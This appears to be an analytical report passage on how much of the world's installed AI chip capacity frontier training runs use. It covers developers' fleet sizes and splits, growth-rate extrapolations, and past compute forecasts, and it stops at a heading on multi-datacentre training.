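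xAI's own fleet was also much smaller in early 2025. It had 200,000 chips in Colossus and, by Epoch AI's estimate of its other sites, roughly another 34,000 elsewhere. A run on 146,000 chips would have taken 73% of Colossus, about 62% of the company's fleet and about 2% of the world's working chips. These figures assume a 100-day run at 40% utilisation, and xAI may have done something quite different. But its whole fleet was only about 3.5% of the world total, so the run could not have taken more than that without chips from other companies.

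Meta has disclosed how many chips it used to train Llama 4 Behemoth, so the run's share of installed chips can be calculated without assuming its length or utilisation. Meta announced the model in 2025 but never released it. The run used 32,000 H100s, less than 5% of Meta's AI chips and about 0.5% of the world's. That is equivalent to about a third of a 100,000-H100 cluster Meta had built in late 2024, which held about 15% of its AI chips at the time. Epoch AI doubts that Meta ever used the whole cluster for one full training run.

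### Whether the share has risen

GPT-4 is a useful starting point because OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before the surge in chip sales. Llama 3.1 405B had 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, so at six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.6e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that this model used about twice as much compute as GPT-4, which means GPT-4 took roughly 2e25 FLOP. Doing that much computation in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 5,900 H100s, or about 18,500 of the A100s in use at the time.

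The world's stock of AI chips in 2022 is harder to establish. A chart from HAI, Stanford's AI research institute, starts at 0.05 million H100e in the first quarter of 2022. Dividing GPT-4's chips by that figure would give a share of 12%, but the figure looks like a single quarter's sales. Epoch AI's records of Nvidia's sales begin in 2022, so they leave out every chip buyers already had.

Epoch AI's separate estimate of the Nvidia stock includes the older chips. By this estimate, the stock grew 2.7-fold in 2024, adding 2.5 million H100 equivalents, so it was about 1.5 million at the end of 2023. Working back through earlier growth rates gives roughly 0.55 million for mid-2022. If Nvidia supplied about 60% of the world's capacity then, as it does now, the total was about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, and training GPT-4 used about 0.6% of it.

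| Model | Approximate training date | H100e occupied | World chips in operation (H100e) | Chip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mid-2022 | 5,900 (calculated) | 0.9 million | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Early 2024 | 16,000 (disclosed) | 1.7 million | 1.0% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Early 2025 | 32,000 (disclosed) | 6.7 million | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 | Early 2025 | 146,000 (calculated) | 6.7 million | 2.2% |
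| Claude Mythos | Around the start of 2026 | 88,000–293,000 (speculative) | 16 million | 0.5–1.8% |

Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, compute per run grew 25-fold and the installed base about 7-fold, so the largest run's share grew by a factor of between three and four. The true increase was probably smaller, because the calculation assumes both runs lasted equally long, and developers have been training for longer. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is also very uncertain. The share has not risen further with the models since Grok 4. Even the high estimate for Mythos gives a smaller share than Grok 4's, and a Claude model trained with just under 1e26 FLOP would have taken less than 0.2%.

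### How large the developers' fleets are

One run takes a small share of the world's chips because each developer has only part of them, uses only part of its fleet for research, and devotes only part of its research to final training runs. Multiplying the three parts gives the yearly share of all the final runs a developer carries out:

**developer's part of world capacity × research part of its fleet × final runs' part of research**

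Epoch AI estimates the fleets of the five American companies it considers to have the most compute. The last two columns below are calculated from its median estimates for the end of 2025, with 16 million H100e as the world total.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Part of world capacity | A 5e26 FLOP run as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
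| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 8% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 12% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 15% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% | 23% |

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company disclosed its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power to computing capacity by assuming that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Including its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, and a GB200, a Blackwell chip worth 2.53 H100e, draws about 2,090. With roughly three of the older Hopper chips, such as the H100, for every two Blackwells, each megawatt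 supports about 945 H100e, so 1,900 megawatts would support about 1.8 million. The full model also includes some A100s, which are less efficient.

Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that implied 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first estimate. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate was 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

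Epoch AI bases its estimate of Anthropic's capacity mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was also only 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The size of Amazon's Indiana campus, where Anthropic is the main or only user, supports an estimate of over a million H100e for Anthropic's total.

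The Google and Meta figures involve more guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that an AI laboratory may not have access to much of its parent company's computing power. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation and used about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, though some of that half also served DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% of the total, with a plausible range of a third to two-thirds.

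### How a developer divides its fleet

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. Research had a larger share in 2024, about 74% by spending. One would expect this shift at a company whose products gained users quickly.

Anthropic puts a larger share of its compute spending towards research. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which draws on press reports, gives $4.1 billion for training models in 2025, which would be about 60% of Anthropic's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

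The last part of the calculation has the least evidence. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs took between 10% (OpenAI) and 23% (MiniMax) of research compute spending. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu compared a year of research spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for most of the work before release. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which made up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, but this is too low because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo.

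Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, since they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but all three spent well under 30% of their research compute on final runs.

OpenAI has about 11% of world capacity. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research compute goes to final training runs, those runs take about 0.5% of world capacity over a year. This estimate applies the 2024 figure for final runs to the fleet of late 2025. A two-quarter installation delay would raise OpenAI's share of world capacity to about 15%, and if final runs also took 30% of research compute, their share would be 2.2%.

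The 0.5% covers all final runs in a year, not just one. It corresponds to 87,000 H100e working all year, which at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation would perform about 1.1e27 FLOP, enough for two runs of 5e26 FLOP. Each run, if it lasted 100 days, would occupy about 0.9% of the world's chips while it ran, the same share as in the direct calculation. The fleet and spending figures therefore show that OpenAI could carry out such runs without an unusual commitment of resources, but they don't show that it has done so.

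Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13–20 July, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work and about 12% to research that AI systems carried out themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither category isolates final training runs. Even if the two didn't overlap, up to 82% could have gone to final runs, so the figures hardly narrow the range. One week is also a poor sample, because the shares depend on whether a large run was under way.

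Anthropic's compute spending is more informative. At the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 1e26 FLOP on H100s would cost $105 million to $210 million. That is 1–2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Several such runs would have left most of the research budget for experiments, synthetic data and other work.

### How fast the fleets are growing

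The leading developers' fleets are growing faster than the world's stock. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Its electrical capacity tripled each year, and more efficient chips accounted for the rest of the growth. The median estimates for Anthropic imply almost sixfold growth in 2025, but that rate is very rough because the estimates for both years are uncertain. Together, the five developers' fleets equalled about 22% of all the capacity sold by the end of 2024 and 31% a year later.

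Compute spending, which You found was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, suggests that both fleets kept growing quickly in 2026. In testimony, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's compute spending for the year at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would mean roughly four times as much computing power as a year earlier.

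If OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold from 1.74 million H100e, it would reach about 7 million at the end of 2026, or 17% of an installed base of 40 million. OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion is consistent with that growth. Long rental contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and at $1.50 an hour, $50 billion would rent 3.8 million H100e throughout the year. A fleet growing fourfold at a constant percentage rate would average about the same. A run of 5e26 FLOP would take only 2% of a fleet of 7 million.

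Anthropic's compute spending has grown even faster, but it is a less reliable guide to capacity. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute cost the company $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second. About half of that was for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

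$9.9 billion would pay for about 3 million H100e throughout the quarter at $1.50 per H100e-hour, or 1.8 million at $2.50. Extrapolated sales imply a world installed base of about 31 million H100e at the end of September, so Anthropic's share would be 6% to 10%. The middle of that range is close to the 7% estimated for the end of 2025, so much of the increase in Anthropic's spending may have gone to higher prices or to keeping pace with the rest of the industry.

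A new company funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. Deals like Anthropic's let a developer use far more chips than its own profits could buy, but they make its expansion depend on lenders' confidence in its future revenue.

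### Chips that no single developer can gather

No developer can use the whole installed base for one run, because other companies need most of it. By the median estimates, OpenAI's four main rivals had about 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 28% of the world's working capacity. Adding OpenAI's fleet brings the share to 38%, leaving over 60% outside these five companies' fleets. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model companies, openly available models, image and video generation, biology and robotics among the likely uses of this remaining capacity.

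Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are among the largest competing uses. Analysts estimate that they took up about half of Meta's AI chips in 2025. These systems support an advertising business with over $200 billion of revenue a year, so Meta would lose a lot of money if it gave all those chips to its research laboratory. Google has a similar advertising business, and cloud customers with contracts to use its chips.

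A developer may not be able to train on all the chips that run its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using capacity that might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI has no operational control over those chips, so it cannot switch them to training.

The stock is also divided among countries. In the supercomputer dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of computing performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The dataset is far from complete, so these shares could be well off if companies in one country disclose more than those in another. Stanford HAI also reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, but a count gives a small server room the same weight as a gigawatt campus, and most data centres contain few AI chips.

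Chinese-designed chips are a small share of the total. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Cambricon add up to about 0.56 million H100e in 2025, or 4% of that year's additions worldwide. China also has Nvidia chips, so its share of the stock is larger than its manufacturers' share. Developers can rent capacity abroad, but an American developer is very unlikely to be able to train its best model on Huawei chips in China.

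Commercial boundaries are easier to cross. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, the parent company of a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 processors to Google from October for $920 million a month. A developer with enough money can therefore rent some of its rivals' chips, but only those the rivals would rather rent out than use.

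### Why a developer concentrates chips in one run

One training run takes a small share of a large fleet. A developer uses those chips for one large model instead of many smaller ones because the benefits of training compute accumulate within a model. Five models trained with 1e26 FLOP each cost as much as one trained with 5e26 FLOP, but running the five side by side generally does not match a single larger model trained with the same methods. The developer can also copy the larger model to any number of chips to serve all its customers, so it pays the training cost only once.

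Developers split a training run across many chips because it would otherwise take too long. The 29,000 H100s that complete a 1e26 run in 100 days would need 500 days for 5e26. By then, competitors would have released several newer models, and the developer's methods would be out of date. Five times as many chips could finish the larger run in 100 days if the network between them is fast enough to keep utilisation up.

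Diminishing gains from extra compute also keep a run's share down, as does the need for chips to run experiments and serve paying customers. Experiments can make all later runs more efficient, and *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press interview with a researcher who works on Claude, says their purpose is to reduce uncertainty before the big training runs. According to Kaplan, developers also use pretraining loss to forecast a model's strength.

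A company that uses 10% of its research compute for final runs could double that share without adding chips by cutting the compute for its other research by 11%. The small share of compute in final runs therefore reflects what companies currently think is worthwhile, and they could raise it quickly if they expected enough benefit from a larger run.

### When one run takes a sizeable fraction

One run can take a sizeable fraction of a data centre's capacity, depending on the site. A 5e26 FLOP run would take 73% of Colossus as it was in March 2025, but only 22% of Amazon's Indiana campus as it was in mid-2026, when it had grown to about 670,000 H100e.

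When applied to one developer's fleet, the claim is true of a young company that puts most of its chips into one model, as xAI probably did in early 2025. It describes OpenAI poorly, because a run of that size would have taken 8% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and would take a much smaller share a year later.

No training run with a public compute estimate has used a tenth of the world's installed AI chips. A run that used a tenth of an installed base of 40 million H100e for 100 days would take about 1.4e28 FLOP, which is 27 times the estimate for Grok 4. Even if all five leading developers had each trained a model with 5e26 FLOP at the same time at the end of 2025, together they would have used less than 5% of the world's working chips.

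A similar-sounding claim about "training" can still be correct if "training" means all research and development. The five developers had 38% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. If each used half of its capacity for research, as OpenAI did, their research took up 19% of the world total, at least twenty times as much as a single 5e26 FLOP run.

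## The argument that training runs will outgrow the available compute

One run takes a small share of the world's AI chips today, but that share would rise every year if runs kept growing faster than the stock. The argument that this cannot continue has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The compute of the largest training runs grows faster than the world's stock of AI chips.
2. Developers cannot keep lengthening their runs, or raising utilisation, for many more years.
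3. No run can use more than all the chips that exist.
4. Therefore the growth of training runs must slow, or the stock of chips must grow faster.

The claim that training runs will outgrow the available compute is an extrapolation. No run will actually exceed the available compute, because a developer cannot train on chips that don't exist. The premises therefore imply that the growth rate of either training runs or available compute will change, but not which one or when.

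### How fast the share would rise

A run's chip share is its compute divided by what the whole stock could compute in the same time. If utilisation stays constant,

**yearly growth of the share = growth of run compute ÷ (growth of stock × growth of run length)**

Run length is in the denominator because a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips for the same compute. If training compute per run grows 5-fold a year and the chip stock grows 2.5-fold, the share doubles every year when run length stays fixed. If runs also lengthen 1.4-fold a year, as they have since 2020, the share grows only 1.43-fold a year.

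The time until the share reaches some ceiling is then

**years = log (ceiling ÷ starting share) ÷ log (yearly growth of the share)**

The table starts from 2% of the world's installed AI chip capacity, roughly Grok 4's share in early 2025, and holds run length fixed. Its two ceilings are the world's entire stock and 7.5% of that stock, which a developer with 15% of the world's capacity could use by committing half of its share to a single run.

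| Growth of run compute | Growth of stock | Growth of share | Years to 7.5% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 5× | 3.3× | 1.5× | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.6× | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 3× | 2.5× | 1.2× | 7.2 | 21 |
| None | 2.5× | 0.4× | Never | Never |

In every case where training runs use a rising share of installed compute, they reach the limit of the developer's compute years before the limit of the world's. If the compute used per run stopped growing, that share would fall by 60% a year and runs would reach neither limit.

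Developers would probably run out of money before a training run needed all the world's chips. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, a run of 5e26 FLOP costs between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. After 5.6 years of growth at that rate, one run would cost around $600 billion to $1.2 trillion.

### Rates from different years

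The 5-fold growth in training runs is a trend since 2020, while the 2.5-fold growth in additions is a trend since 2024. Dividing the first by the second assumes that the older trend still holds.

Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia chips covers 2019 to early 2025, which is closer to the period of the training trend, and gives growth of 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the share would have grown about 2.2-fold a year at fixed run length, slightly faster than in the first row of the table. But the estimate leaves out Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI thought might provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips. If TPU capacity grew faster than Nvidia's, so did the world's total stock. The estimate also uses 16-bit speeds, but this makes little difference to the growth rate.

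Comparing individual models gives a lower rate. Between GPT-4 in mid-2022 and Grok 4 in early 2025, compute per run grew about 3.3-fold a year and the installed base about 2.1-fold, so the largest run's share of the installed base grew about 1.6-fold a year. That share has not visibly risen since. The claim that runs grow faster than the installed base therefore has good support up to early 2025 but no public support after that.

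### Smaller runs than outsiders assumed

If the largest run's share of the world's AI chips had doubled every year since Grok 4, it would be nearly 7% at the end of 2026. A run as large as the highest public guess for a completed run would use about a tenth of that share. The next table restarts the calculation at the end of 2026 for runs of several sizes. It assumes an installed base of 40 million H100e, 100 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, and a share that doubles every year from then on.

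| Starting point | Starting share | Reaches 7.5% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, early 2025 | 2% | Early 2027 | Late 2030 |
| 1e27 FLOP, end of 2026 | 0.7% | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |
| 5e26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 0.4% | Spring 2031 | Early 2035 |
| 1e26 FLOP, end of 2026 | 0.07% | Autumn 2033 | Mid-2037 |

At this rate of growth, halving the starting size postpones every date by one year. A tenfold error in that size, the margin for estimates that Epoch AI calls "likely", moves the dates 3.3 years earlier or later.

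The row for 1e26 FLOP fits most of the Claude models released in 2026, but may not fit other companies' models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, reports that Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, although Anthropic cannot see their data. If McCandlish is right, rivals need larger runs to produce comparable models, and the rows for 5e26 and 1e27 fit those runs better.

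McCandlish also expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if runs barely grow. Developers would then have less reason to keep multiplying their training compute by five. The share would stay small because developers preferred to use their chips for something else, and the world's stock would never become the limit.

### Gains that can happen only once

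A developer can get more operations out of the same chips by using lower precision, raising utilisation or training for longer. Each of these gains delays the crossing by a fixed time:

**delay in years = log (gain) ÷ log (yearly growth of the share)**

| Change | Gain | Delay if the share grows 2× a year | Delay if it grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 40% to 60% | 1.5× | 0.6 years | 1.0 years |
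| Training moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic | 2× | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| Runs lengthen from 100 days to 8.6 months | 2.6× | 1.4 years | 2.3 years |
| All three | 7.9× | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |

The move to 8-bit arithmetic is the easiest of the three to predict. In 2024 Epoch AI expected frontier runs to complete it by 2030, and noted that Inflection-2's developer already had. Some of the gain may already have been made, however. Nobody outside xAI knows what precision Grok 4 used. If it was 8-bit, the run's share was closer to 1% than 2%, and xAI can't get the same gain again.

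Utilisation could easily fall instead. If the share of installed capacity that frontier runs need doubles every year, doing half of a run's operations in reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation would make runs outgrow the available compute 1.3 years sooner.

Training runs should reach their economic limit on length around 2027. The compute used per run could then grow more slowly, though Epoch AI notes that developers could compensate by using more chips. In that case, compute per run would keep growing 5-fold a year, but its share of the stock would double every year instead of growing 1.43-fold.

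Higher utilisation and longer training times can postpone the point at which training runs outgrow the available compute, but only by a few years. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and a run has to end before it produces a finished model.

### Whether the stock could grow faster

Training runs would also stay within the available compute if the stock of chips grew as fast as the runs. The stock grew 2.5-fold last year, so last year's additions make up 60% of the present stock. To grow 5-fold this year, it would need additions equal to four times the present stock, or about 6.7 times last year's additions. With chips that give 49% more performance per dollar, spending on chips would have to rise about 4.5-fold in one year. If total capital spending rose in proportion, the five hyperscalers would go from $777 billion in 2026 to about $3.5 trillion in 2027.

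Factories could not deliver that many chips so soon anyway, because memory and packaging are in short supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that a chip factory takes three to five years to build.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the delays get longer as the sums get larger. Its estimates of the wait at each level of investment are:

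| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

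Investors do not know what a model will earn, so they prefer to increase spending in steps, checking the revenue from each before paying for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. A trillion-dollar cluster would have arrived around 2030 on the trend at the time, but longer waits would postpone it to about 2035.

Spending in 2026 has not followed this pattern so far. The analysis started from an OpenAI compute budget growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI later planned to triple its spending in 2026. Waits can also be much shorter than usual, as when xAI completed Colossus in 122 days. But a company can raise its spending quickly by renting data centres that others began years earlier, so one year of fast growth is weak evidence against the argument.

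Slower growth of the stock is at least as plausible as faster growth, and it would bring the crossing forward. If capital spending levels off after 2027, as financial analysts expect, the stock will reach roughly 450 to 650 million H100e by the end of 2030. If frontier training runs use 1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and grow 5-fold a year, a run at the end of 2030 would need about 180 million H100s for 100 days, or 28% to 41% of the stock. If the share only doubled each year, it would be 12%.

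### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have been fairly accurate about the supply of chips. They did less well on the size of training runs.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI calculated that if training compute kept growing 4-fold a year, a frontier run in 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP and need almost 20 million H100e. The chip figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic, and at 40% utilisation the run would take about 146 days. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get at most about 20% of production, so manufacturers would have to make about 100 million H100e.

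Epoch AI then estimated what the industry could supply:

- It put the production of leading-edge wafers at 100,000 to 330,000 a month, growing 5% to 20% a year, for a total of 10 to 37 million wafers by 2030.
- It assumed that about 20% of these wafers would go to data centre GPUs, and that limits on packaging and memory would hold growth in the number of GPU dies to between 30% and 100% a year.
- It gave one developer 10% to 40% of the chips, with about 80% of those available for training and runs lasting two to nine months.

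The median projection was that one developer could use 100 million H100e for a single training run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100e, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. If that developer has 20% of the world's chips, the median implies a world total of around 600 million H100e. This projection is separate from the estimate that the whole world must make 100 million H100e to support a run of 2e29 FLOP.

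Supply is ahead of the requirement. Buyers will have acquired about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, and the total should pass 100 million in 2027 or 2028 even if additions stop growing after 2026. The projected 600 million H100e is close to the top of the range for 2030 if spending stays flat. Training runs are at or slightly below the forecast path. Growth of 4-fold a year from Llama 3.1 405B in mid-2024 would bring the largest runs to about 1.1e27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and public estimates for the largest completed runs range from 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP.

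If both continued on these paths, a run on 20 million H100e would take only 3% to 4% of the world's chips at the end of 2030. With 16-bit arithmetic and a limit of 100 days, it would take 9% to 13%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that chip production is unlikely to stop the trend before 2030 if investment continues. It judges that a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4 is possible by then, while the trend requires one 10,000 times the size. The trend figure matches Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP, so the two assessments may not be independent.

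*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted both AI chip capacity and training runs for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It predicted that total chip capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, with 1.35-fold from better chips and 1.65-fold from more production, and that the leading company's share would grow 1.5-fold a year. The table compares these predictions with later estimates, using OpenAI as the leading company. The later figures for the end of 2026 are extrapolations.

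| | Forecast of April 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million working |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 50 million sold, 40 million working |
| Leader's share, around the end of 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11% of those working |
| Leader's share, around the end of 2026 | 14% | 14% of chips sold, 17% of those working |
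| Largest run finished by early 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 3e26 to 1e27 FLOP (speculative) |

Dean's forecasts of the stock and of the leader's share were very close. In the stock forecast, two errors partly cancelled out, because the starting figure was too high and the stock then tripled in 2025 instead of doubling. Dean also expected xAI to gain 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that its whole fleet was about 0.6 million at the end of that year.

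The predicted run was between 4 and 13 times too large, if the guesses for Mythos are right and no rival secretly trained something bigger. Dean assumed that the leading company would have 9% of the world's 18 million H100e and put 40% of its compute into training runs. That is about 650,000 H100e, or 3.6% of the world's stock, for eight months. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 4e27 FLOP. The developers with published or reported accounts put only 10% to 23% of their research spending into final runs, and research uses only part of their compute. Dean had labelled the chip figures an informed forecast, but the large error is in the division of a company's compute, which Dean had labelled a best guess.

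A forecast for one run also understates total demand for training compute, because several developers train at once. If each run's share of available compute doubled every year, five runs of equal size would together reach the world ceiling 2.3 years before a single run did. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that by 2030, 11 models a year would use at least a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI found that all its projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030, so it reduced its assumed investment. In the revised median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the run uses a $200 billion cluster. Investment then grows only 20% a year because power and chips are scarce.

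### How much room the leading developers have

A developer whose stock of AI chips grows faster than the world's can enlarge its training runs for years without any increase in total chip production. In 2025, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled while the world's tripled.

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how long such growth could last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute, and their fleets grow 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and the result depends heavily on the inputs.

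| Developers | Starting share | Growth of their fleets | Growth of world stock | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 2.9 |
| Five leading developers | 38% | 4× | 3× | 2.6 |

OpenAI's plans suggest that its computing power will approach the world's stock more slowly. The company expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If they reached 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, their power would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from 3-fold before. If chips kept becoming more efficient at the same rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year, only slightly faster than the world's stock.

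The remaining chips are also hard to get because other companies have reserved many of them under long contracts. Prices would rise as the leading developers competed to buy out those contracts.

Once frontier developers had taken most of the world's compute, their fleets could grow only as fast as the total. For both to grow 4-fold a year, Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, spending must grow 2.7-fold annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, or roughly 6% of the present world economy. The first increase would have to be even larger, because if installed compute has been growing 3-fold a year, growing 4-fold the next year requires adding 4.5 times as much new capacity as the year before. Epoch AI thinks this could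 happen only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

### What happens when the ceiling is reached

Epoch AI argues that progress would not hit a "wall" in 2029 if growth in frontier compute slowed. Flat spending would still add chips for years, each new generation would be better than the last, and companies could keep training new models with the compute they had. In the formula, the run's share of the stock would stop rising, so run compute would grow at the same rate as the stock. Growth would fall from 5-fold a year to about 2.5-fold if additions kept their present pace, or to between 1.5- and 2-fold if spending levelled off.

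A developer could postpone even that by moving chips from other work into its largest run. When OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, Epoch AI estimated that this might let developers keep enlarging runs 5-fold a year for another one or two years. The share of the fleet used for the largest run would grow about 2.3-fold a year, or about 5-fold in two years. A 5e26 FLOP run would use 8% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and two years of this growth would raise the largest run's share to about 40%.

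Moving chips from experiments to a training run slows the search for better methods, and moving them from inference means turning away paying customers. The second option looks especially expensive at present. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower compute growth would affect what AI can do. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

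In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need compute. If researchers double the compute for experiments at a steady rate, algorithms settle into steady growth too, at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. When training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, the result is

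**future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)**

where each growth rate is a logarithm. Slowing from 4-fold to 2-fold a year halves the logarithm, so a time horizon that doubled every seven months would double every 14.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after compute growth slows.

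Whitfill and colleagues tested how time horizon relates to training compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods barely change. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a common slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within families. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after correcting for differences in how much data each model had received. They do not treat the result as decisive, since it comes from only two families.

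The model's most doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. If researchers' work is also a real constraint, and AI systems can do much of it, algorithms could keep improving quickly after compute growth slows, and the predicted delays would be too long. METR's finding that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration supports this possibility. Tadepalli's analysis supports the model instead, because it attributes much of the same acceleration to extra research compute. In both accounts, the total compute available for research matters more than the size of the largest run, so a developer could run short of chips for experiments long before any single run needed close to the world's stock of them.

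## Training one model across several data centres

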